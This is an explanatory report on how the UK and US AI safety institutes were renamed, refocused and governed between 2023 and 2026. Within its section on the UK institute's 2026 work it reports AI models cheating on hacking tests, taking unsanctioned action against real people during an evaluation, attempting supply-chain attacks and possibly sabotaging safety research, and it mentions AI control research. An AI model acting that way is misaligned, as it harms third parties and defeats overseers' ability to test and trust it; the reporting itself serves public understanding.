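Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, chose the fourth name and announced it at the Munich Security Conference.

| Name | From | Ministers | Stated reason | Money announced | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 | Sunak and Donelan | Build British capability and spread safe AI | £100 million to start | Prime minister and technology secretary |
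| Frontier AI Taskforce | September 2023 | Donelan | Acknowledge its role in evaluating risk | None new | Science ministry |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Sunak and Donelan | Make the safety research permanent | General pledge for the rest of the decade | Science ministry |
| AI Security Institute | February 2025 | Kyle | Reflect a focus on risks with security implications | None new | Science ministry, then Cabinet Office |

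The institute kept its name in its last move, in July 2026. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the science ministry and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The transfer put the institute close to the prime minister's office again after nearly three years.

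### What "safety" and "security" cover

AI safety usually means preventing harm from systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, or that hurt people in normal use. AI security usually means protecting against people who cause harm on purpose, such as a criminal who uses a model to plan a fraud or a hacker who steals the model.

The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), put both safety and security "in scope". It listed four areas for early tests:

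- Dual-use capabilities: whether a model could help somebody commit cybercrime, develop biological or chemical weapons, or run a disinformation campaign.
- Societal impacts: psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and effects on democracy.
- System safety and security: how well a model's safeguards hold up against people who try to break them.
- Loss of control: whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

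Tests of dual-use capabilities and safeguards are mostly about security, because they measure what a hostile person could do with a model. Bias is a safety problem under the usual definition, or an ethical one, because a model can discriminate without anyone intending it to.

Loss of control is harder to classify as safety or security. It is a safety problem in that it can happen without a hostile person. But it could cause damage on the scale that national security agencies prepare for, and operators have to handle a model that deceives them much like an attacker. Some of the institute's researchers do this in their work on "AI control", which looks for ways to limit the damage a model can do even if it is working against its overseers. A government could drop loss of control from an institute's remit if it defines security by the type of attacker, but would probably keep it if it defines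 security by the severity of the harm.

### What ministers said in February 2025

The first announcement left this unclear. The institute would work on "serious AI risks with security implications", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. All the examples involved people misusing AI: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and the announcement did not mention loss of control.

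Kyle also said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Hogarth agreed, saying that its focus "from the start has been on security".

Kyle addressed loss of control ten days later, in his written statement to Parliament. He warned that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the government should not ignore them. Kyle (2025) repeated the point in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He presented loss of control as a future risk, after current security risks, but it was still in the remit.

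The statement also claimed that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", but the institute's original plans contradict this. The founding paper proposed testing for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and gave tools for finding bias in training data as an example of possible research. The launch announcement, reprinted in Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute*, promised to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

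Kyle's claim is closer to the truth about the institute's work. By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute defined societal impacts as how interacting with AI systems affects people and what tasks they use them for, with no mention of bias or discrimination. In November 2024, three months before the renaming, the institute listed the targets of its tests as cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and "the impacts on society". Bias had therefore largely disappeared from the institute's descriptions of its work about a year before Kyle removed it from the remit.

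### What the institute published before and after

The institute's first big public summary under its new name covered almost the same subjects as before. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report drew on two years of tests in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and "human influence". The first four match the November 2024 list, and "human influence" is a narrower version of that list's impacts on society.

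The AI Security Institute's blog allows a fuller comparison. It lists 23 posts from the year before the renaming and 72 from the 20 months after it, up to late October 2026. The table counts each post once, by its main subject. Some posts could fit in two rows, so small differences mean little.

| Main subject | Year before | 20 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and model behaviour | 2 | 18 |
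| Cyber, chemical and biological capabilities | 2 | 10 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 9 |
| Safeguards and model security | 1 | 6 |
| Crime | 0 | 3 |
| Bias and discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Tools, methods, partnerships and news | 16 | 26 |

The share of posts about loss of control grew the most, from 9% to 25%. Every subject's share rose partly because general news and announcements took up most of the blog in its first year. The blog also covers only part of the institute's work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

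The work on crime was new, and its three posts covered how AI might enable future crimes, how to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and how to measure a model's usefulness for fraud. Kyle had also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Open models were already in scope in 2023, but in 2026 the institute published several evaluations of Chinese ones, including a joint assessment with the US centre of Kimi K3's hacking ability.

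Research on society continued in a narrower form. The human influence team measured how well chatbots can change people's political opinions, in a study published in *Science* in December 2025. It also studied whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, why they flatter their users, and whether they identify themselves as AI when asked. Several of these topics are close to the speech questions that ministers had said the institute would avoid. Seven weeks after the renaming, the institute announced 20 grants for "systemic safety", meaning the safety of AI as it spreads through society. The competition for these grants had opened the previous October.

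One series, labelled "Safety Cases", did stop. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the six months before the renaming, the institute published three posts under this label, the last on 10 February 2025, four days before the name changed. It has not used the label since. The red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, still published an example of a safety case that May. The institute also introduced new labels, "Control" and later "Model Transparency", for research on restraining and overseeing AI systems.

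### Alignment funding and the 2026 reports on model behaviour

In February 2026, after it was renamed, the institute announced funding for 60 projects in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The £27 million total included money from new partners. Nothing on the institute's blog from the year before the renaming was comparable in size. Alignment would have been an obvious place to cut if the new name had pushed out work on loss of control, because much alignment research has no immediate use for the police or the security services.

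The institute then published a series of reports on how models behave when nobody has asked them to do harm. In April 2026 it tested whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research and studied what makes models act against their users' intentions. In May it examined whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability.

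The most serious case happened during one of the institute's own routine evaluations of hacking ability, when AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute published an incident report and tightened the security of its testing systems. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems depend on. It had also run simulations with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which carried out this kind of unauthorised attack more often than earlier OpenAI models.

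The incident shows why the two halves of the remit are difficult to separate. The institute was testing for a security risk, how much a model could help hackers, and found a loss-of-control problem. An institute that studied only human misuse might have treated the agents' behaviour as a fault in the test.

By November 2026, the institute's most prominent advice to the government was about loss of control. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out the risks of AI systems that help to build their successors. Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee their conclusion, held with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s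 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), and he gave it the job of proposing international standards.

The change of name to "security" did not stop the work, but it did not necessarily cause the growth. Models became much better at acting on their own in 2025 and 2026, so almost any testing institute would have had more of this behaviour to study.

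### Staff, budget and leadership

The institute also grew. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) gives a count of 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The number had passed 30 by May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Two years later the institute had about 100 employees. That figure seems to include all staff, so comparing it with the earlier counts would overstate the growth in researchers.

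The Star put the government's funding for the institute at £360 million in May 2026, which appears to be a total for several years. The Associated Press's comparison of the British and American budgets implies about £60 million a year. In October the chancellor added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That sum may also cover several years. By any of these measures, the institute still has substantial funding.

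The institute's leadership changed more than its research did. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced Oliver Ilott as its head. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the appointment as a sign that the focus on national security would last. That was reasonable, and Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's mission had "sharpened". But the alignment grants and the spring 2026 reports on sabotage and oversight also came out under him.

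By November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the directors, which meant the institute had had at least three sets of directors in about 15 months. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, who had helped to build the institute's research programme, had stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and become vice-chair. The research continued through these changes, but the institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and therefore on personal trust, which new leaders may have to rebuild.

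### The objections

When the institute was renamed, people already suspected the government of losing interest in AI safety. Days earlier, Britain had joined the US in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI, as UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* noted.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected on the day of the announcement, but over the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory rather than over bias. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier models in defence. She argued that these models have security weaknesses, and that an adversary could extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She warned that superficial testing "under the banner of security" could clear such systems before they were ready, and wanted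 evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships.

Published evidence gives little support to her fear of superficial testing. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It has published unflattering results about models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although it depends on both companies for access. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that, before GPT-5 was released, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them. The founding paper also ruled out declaring any system "safe".

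Khlaaf's other concerns are harder to settle. Since the renaming, the institute has signed new partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it still has no power to demand information. Companies do not tell its researchers how they train their top models, so it cannot carry out the fully independent evaluation she asked for. Kyle wrote that the defence laboratory was helping to assess what models could contribute to dual-use science, which has both civilian and military uses. None of the 72 posts describes approving a model for the armed forces, but outsiders would probably not learn about such work if the institute did it privately.

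Other critics objected that the remit no longer covered bias and discrimination. Kyle replied that his ministry dealt with those issues elsewhere. In his letter to Onwurah, he named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports new ways of dealing with bias in AI, and the ministry's work on AI assurance.

Both existed, so the reply was accurate, but neither replaced the work promised in the founding paper. The institute was supposed to test frontier models for biased outputs before and after release, using access that companies had given it. The programme instead supported other people's solutions, and the assurance staff mainly developed and promoted methods for organisations to use. The institute was also meant to build on the work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the ministry had broken up a month before Kyle's letter.

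The record therefore supports Kyle's account of the institute's actual work and his critics' account of its remit. The institute had published no research on bias before it was renamed, but the renaming ended the expectation that it would eventually do some. It also became less certain that other bodies would do this work when Burnham abolished the ministry, because the government's fact sheet on the changes did not mention bias or AI assurance.

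## How control moves to political leaders: the US centre from 2023 to 2026

The US centre has had three names in three years, but officials have substantially rewritten its list of tasks only once, in June 2025. The changes that most affected its work came a year later, in 2026, and had little to do with its name. Officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reviews of AI models, two directors left within about three months, and staff began reporting informally to the White House. Some of this is on the public record and some comes from journalists' anonymous sources, so the table's last column gives the evidence for each change.

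| Aspect | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Evidence for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June | CAISSI by mid-October | Official |
| Remit | Testing and guidelines for AI safety | Adds adversaries' models and opposition to foreign regulation | Almost the same list of tasks | Official |
| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly, from February 2024 | Kelly leaves in February | Collin Burns leaves in April and Chris Fall in July; acting director since | Public, but no official reason for Burns's removal |
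| Publication | Results on American models | Results on Chinese models | Reported pause from June; some Chinese results and general guidance since | Anonymous for the instruction; letters from Congress for its effects |
| Reporting line | Commerce Department, through NIST | The same | Informally to the White House as well | Anonymous |

### From Biden's order to the second name

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later, on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London announcing the US AI Safety Institute. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the Commerce Department created the institute "at the direction of" Biden. That is a fair description of the politics, though legally the decision was the department's.

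Under its first name, the institute published test results for American AI models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. Later that year it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with the UK institute, and the two published their findings. Anyone could then read government measurements of these commercial models, though the institutes did not rule on whether either was safe to release.

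On 20 January 2025, President Trump repealed Biden's order. This ended developers' duty to report their training runs and safety tests, and left the government more dependent on the institute's voluntary agreements. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement order (Federal Register, 2025) that required officials to review what agencies had done under the old one. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February.

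Lutnick announced the second name on 3 June 2025. Under his statement, the centre kept most of its technical work: guidelines, voluntary agreements with developers, and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the centre would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing.

Most of the tasks he added concerned foreign countries. The centre would study adversaries' AI systems, track how widely people were adopting foreign AI, oppose foreign regulation and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

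The institute had described its subject as the whole range of risks from AI, including those to public safety and individual rights. Lutnick said its evaluations would instead concentrate on "demonstrable risks" to national security.

Lutnick complained that governments had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute never had the power to censor or regulate anyone, so the complaint makes more sense as a criticism of Biden's policies in general.

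The centre's new task of opposing foreign regulation conflicts with its testing work. If it found that an American model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the finding would be a good argument for the foreign rules the centre is supposed to oppose. There is no public evidence that this conflict has altered a test result, but it gives the centre's managers a reason to prefer reassuring results.

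The technical work continued after the renaming. In autumn 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering their security and how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for the centre to carry out such evaluations and publish them where appropriate.

By March 2026 the centre's managers were describing it mainly in economic and strategic terms. The five focus areas that its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented to NIST's advisers that month were:

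- the adoption of AI throughout the US economy;
- an international environment that favours American AI;
- competition between the US and China;
- the secure deployment of American AI;
- the protection of American AI from adversaries.

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities would fit under secure deployment, but readers would not guess from the list that the centre began as a safety institute.

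### Two directors in about three months

The White House seems to have begun helping to run the centre in about April 2026. An unnamed senior Commerce Department official gave that date to The Information, Reuters reported in October. Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre.

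Also in April, Collin Burns served as the centre's director for four days. He had been a researcher at Anthropic and was known for work on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The White House stepped in to remove him, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The administration gave no detailed public explanation for the removal. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes it to Burns's ties to Anthropic, and Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's dislike of the company. A letter to Lutnick from Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, says only that "many believe" this was the reason (Khanna, 2026).

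The dispute with Anthropic was real. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude model for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a risk to the defence supply chain, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). But at about the same time, The Daily Signal, citing Axios, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability.

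A director who recently worked for a company that the centre tests has a conflict of interest. Governments usually handle this through recusal, keeping the official out of decisions about the former employer. The institute had hired Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, and most people with experience of frontier models have worked for a company that builds them. A general ban on former employees of these companies would make it hard for the centre to find a technically qualified director. If only Anthropic's former staff were unacceptable, the problem was the administration's quarrel with the company.

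Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned after about three months. Officials confirmed his departure on 20 July, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). SAN counted him as the third leader to leave within a year. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) that the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

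The centre's acting director also has to manage an institute with thousands of employees. Because the centre depends on voluntary cooperation, it needs somebody with the time and authority to negotiate with the heads of AI companies. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without giving a reason, the part of its website that described the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The removal does not mean that the agreements ended, but it made it harder for outsiders to check what the companies had promised.

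### The June order and the halt to public reports

Trump signed an order on frontier AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. Its text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The order asked developers to submit new models for voluntary government review before release. In the opening section, the White House promised not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but the order gave the government a larger role in examining models than Trump's earlier policy had.

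The order also brought in other agencies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that it gave the NSA authority to make some of the judgements about advanced models. The centre's list of tasks specifies unclassified evaluations, while the NSA, an intelligence agency, keeps most of its work secret, so giving the NSA more responsibility probably reduced the share of the work that the public would see.

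A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the article and described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would learn.

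No official has published the instruction, but members of Congress have treated the pause as fact. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, was the first to object publicly. On 30 June he asked for the centre to resume publishing its evaluations (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, when Democrats took up the subject, more than a month after Budd wrote.

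Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, argued more from competition than from safety. He wrote that the centre's research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks, and that officials should "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". This argument is useful to the centre's supporters because it fits the administration's own aims. If the centre exists to help American industry, it makes little sense to keep its findings from most of that industry.

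Budd addressed the letter to Kratsios and Cairncross. He sent copies to Lutnick, whose department the centre belongs to, and to the treasury secretary, the homeland security secretary and the White House chief of staff. Budd, a senator from the president's party, evidently thought that the two White House officials could decide what the centre published. That gives some on-the-record support to the anonymous account of their role in running it.

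The pause was only partial. On 17 July the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judges the model probably the most capable of its kind when it came out in June, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. It lagged less in hacking, where it roughly matched an Anthropic model released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 also appeared to resist some attacks better than other Chinese models of its type, but NIST warned that people who run such a model themselves can get round its safeguards.

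On 13 August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick why the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which he considered an important omission from the assessment. He linked the gap to the lack of a permanent leader, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). The omission is odd because examining Chinese models for propaganda was one of the few tasks the Trump administration had given the centre.

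The centre also continued to publish technical guidance. In October it joined the NSA and other agencies in publishing advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. In November it released the draft on measuring uplift, numbered SP 2400-801, and NIST gave the public until 22 February 2027 to comment. In early December the draft was the centre's most recent item on NIST's list of AI news.

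Since June, the centre has published findings about Chinese models and advice about methods, but apparently no safety results for a named American model. Most Americans use American models, and these are the models that companies submit for review under the June order.

The reported reason for the centre's pause in publishing research was the work of putting the order into effect. The administration finished its main task under the order, the testing framework, in August, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing. There was a reasonable case for a short pause on other grounds. Companies being asked to hand over unreleased models would want to know what the government might publish about them, and a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards can help attackers if it comes out before the developer has fixed the problem.

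### The unpublished testing framework

The framework sets out how the government tests frontier models under the June order. The centre plays a part in it, according to Reuters, but outsiders know little about how the framework works. The White House had not released it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies over the secrecy under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and go to court if an agency withholds them. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, described the group's concern that secrecy could hide corruption or the manipulation of AI systems. Protect Democracy has not shown that either happened.

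The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to produce key documents. This is stronger evidence than the anonymous reports about the centre because The Information had seen the office's letter.

Some secrecy about tests is sensible, because a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to answer them, and a published test for knowledge of biological weapons might be dangerous. But neither reason justifies hiding the whole framework. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish which risks it tests for, which agency does the work, how long a review takes and what happens after a bad result.

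NIST, by contrast, normally publishes drafts, collects comments and revises them, as it is doing with the centre's paper on uplift. Anyone can comment on the government's proposed method for measuring uplift for 90 days, but people outside the government and the participating companies cannot find out whether officials use that method when they review a real model.

It was also hard to tell who was responsible for these decisions. Senate Democrats addressed their 3 August letter about access to advanced models, the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), to six people: the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and Cairncross. They did not address it to the NSA, which has authority under the June order.

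In June the Commerce Department had used compulsory powers on similar models, ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and citing national security. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called the ban on foreign users chaotic and argued that weakened agencies, contradictory aims and outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI. Without published test results, outsiders could not judge whether technical evidence justified such an order.

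### How "Super Intelligence" reached the centre's name

The third name began with President Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence". At the launch of his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said he could not stand the name because the technology was not artificial but "pure genius". According to Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Trump suggested "supreme intelligence" in December 2025. On 19 September 2026 he polled his followers on "superior", "extreme" and "supreme", and three days later he told the UN General Assembly that he had chosen "super".

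The order of 29 September made this government policy and added that the administration "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

NIST apparently made no separate announcement of the centre's new name. Its list of AI news doesn't include one, but the list also omits the GLM-5.2 assessment, so it may be incomplete. Judging by other documents, the name changed between 30 September, when NIST retitled its general page on AI, and 12 October, by which time Reuters was using the new name.

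The Defense Department also renamed the NSA's AI Security Center, which advised on protecting AI systems from attack. By mid-October the NSA, which is part of the department, was calling it the Super Intelligence Security Center. The guidance on AI incidents that NSA (2026) announced that month therefore came from two centres with "Super Intelligence" in their names.

Some companies took up the president's term. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used the term in a call with investors. Officials used it too. On 13 November, during a nationwide halt to flights, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible. He replied, perhaps as a joke, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember."

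Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly everything, but the order applies the term to all AI, including simple systems that sort email. When the centre now writes about the risks of super intelligence, readers have to work out whether it means today's models or something much more powerful.

The third name otherwise changed very little, since the tasks on the centre's page stayed almost the same. It matters mainly as a sign of who was in charge. It came from a president's preference about vocabulary, whereas Lutnick had chosen the second name for his own department's centre and gave reasons related to its work.

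### The Super Intelligence Force and the move towards the White House

In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would also take part. Trump also made Clayton his "AI czar", an informal title for an official who coordinates policy across departments.

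The Force's main job is to carry out the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact between the White House and six frontier developers. Trump had asked for the pact in September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, and wanted the companies to do "tremendous self-policing". *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

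Clayton knows this model well, because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. American stockbrokers belong to a self-regulatory organisation that writes their rules, inspects their firms and fines violators. It works under a statute, and the commission must approve most of its rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI version would need a public agency with similar knowledge and authority to supervise it. The centre has some of the knowledge but no authority, and the Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

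The plan could make the centre more useful or leave it with less to do. An industry organisation would need tests and standards, and the centre's official tasks include helping companies write voluntary standards. But if the companies wrote and checked their own standards and dealt directly with Clayton, the centre would no longer be their main point of contact.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. It cited an unnamed White House official, who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Neither the White House nor the department immediately commented to Reuters.

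The Associated Press reported something similar on 8 November. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, and instead gave a statement describing the Force and the president's commitment to American leadership.

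Both reports described authority moving to the White House, although the first cited an official who defended the move and the second cited former officials who feared repercussions for colleagues. The Information described a planned transfer of three people, while the Associated Press described an informal request and did not say how many people it covered. Neither report establishes that the three officials had moved by December.

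The move would matter a great deal to such a small office. If the centre still has about a dozen staff, as it did in 2024, three senior officials would make up a quarter of them.

An informal arrangement is also hard for Congress to oversee. The centre formally remains part of NIST, so Lutnick is responsible for it, but he could attribute a decision to the White House, while Kratsios and Cairncross could say that the centre is his responsibility. The House bill to write the centre into law would keep it in NIST but would probably not stop its staff from taking informal instructions from elsewhere.

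### Independence, influence and money

Critics of the new arrangement fear that political appointees could change or suppress test results to please the technology industry. They consider this most serious for decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would be staffed by "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Nobody has yet publicly identified a result that the White House altered, but this is weak evidence against interference because unpublished results are hard to identify.

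The Associated Press compared the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and sets safety standards. That agency also answers to a cabinet secretary, so political supervision alone does not prevent honest testing. But Congress gave the agency its duties and powers in law, and it publishes test results so drivers can look up how a particular car performed.

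Supporters of moving the centre closer to the president argue that independence is worth little if nobody uses the results. Transformer argued that the American system for vetting models had little influence on outcomes, even though American companies make the best models. If the centre found a serious danger in a model, it could not stop the company from releasing it. A president, or an official who speaks for him, could at least put pressure on the company. Supporters also hope that closeness to Trump would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

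The money had not arrived by November 2026, and the centre still had $10 million a year. That was about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, although the leading American developers are far larger than any British one. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The Commerce Department had much larger sums for other technology projects, and in 2026 it agreed to award $500 million to the technology company SandboxAQ, enough to run the centre for 50 years. Congress had voted that money for other purposes, so Lutnick could not simply have given it to the centre, but an increase that was small by the department's standards would transform the centre's budget.

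Prominence has not helped the centre much either. If the anonymous Commerce official is right, Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to run it for about seven months when the Associated Press published its report. In that time the centre lost two directors, paused its public reports and received no known increase in funding. The timing does not prove that White House control caused these problems, and the official who defended the move blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A formal, well-funded arrangement might work better than the informal one.

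Britain's institute also moved closer to the head of government in 2026 and kept publishing uncomfortable findings, so working close to a political leader does not necessarily stop a testing institute from publishing them. This is only a partial test, though, because the prime minister wanted the institute's warning about loss of control published, and another prime minister might not.

The halt to publication did more harm than any other change to the American centre. A new director could restore its leadership within months, and its June 2025 remit still allows it to test for the most serious risks. Reporting to the White House would also be less worrying if the centre published its results. Researchers could then compare them with the UK institute's findings on many of the same models and question any American findings that were milder.

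## How names and remits spread between countries

Other governments quickly copied the British and American institutes, but most did not copy their later name changes. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India all still had an "AI safety institute" in late 2026. Australia founded one after Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The international network that connects most of these bodies also removed the word from its title in December 2025.

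### How summits produced institutes

The Bletchley summit supplied a model, and the Seoul declaration of May 2024 supported efforts to create safety institutes, research programmes or similar bodies. The international network of AI safety institutes then made such a body useful, because member countries needed one to attend the network's technical meetings and run its tests.

Five of the seven countries compared below launched or announced an institute within two weeks of an international meeting:

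- Canada launched its institute on 12 November 2024 and South Korea on 27 November. The network held its first meeting on 21 November.
- India announced its institute on 30 January 2025 and France on 31 January. The Paris summit opened on 10 February.
- Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025. The network met in San Diego on 4 and 5 December.

The meetings clearly affected the timing, but they may not have caused the decisions. Canada, for example, set aside money for its institute in its April 2024 budget, seven months before it launched.

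Britain also helped directly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that other countries set up similar organisations "often with UK assistance". They count ten such countries, which is probably too many, because the network's ten members include the UK itself and the European Union, and not every member has a testing institute.

The shared name makes it more likely that governments copied the design than that they each arrived at it independently, though they all faced the same new technology. India used it without belonging to the network, so membership cannot be the only reason the name spread. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations imitate respected peers when they are unsure what works. In 2024 nobody knew how a government should test frontier models, and Britain's approach was the best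 known.

### The network drops "safety"

In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aimed "to advance AI safety". They would help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce the harm.

At the San Diego meeting a year later, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK institute announced the name change on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), and a government press release followed the next day. Britain became the network's coordinator.

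The UK government's stated reason was that the science of measurement had to keep up with the technology. That explains why the members wanted to work on measurement, which they were already doing under the old name, but not why they removed "safety". The press release also linked the work to public trust, adoption and jobs, whereas the founding statement had focused on risk.

The network may have dropped "safety" from its name for political reasons. The British and American governments had already removed the word from the names of their own institutes, and no member was likely to object to "measurement, evaluation and science". The new name may also have been chosen for accuracy. Of the ten members, only Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had a body called an AI safety institute by then, so the old title no longer described half of the network.

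No public document shows that Washington or London demanded the change. An Australian briefing written on 24 November, less than two weeks before the meeting, still used the old name. This suggests that the members settled on the new name late, or at least that Australian officials did not yet treat it as settled.

The network ran its best-known joint tests before it was renamed. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, whether it invented facts, and how well it performed in several languages. Two larger exercises followed in 2025. One compared models' safeguards across languages, and the other tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber threats.

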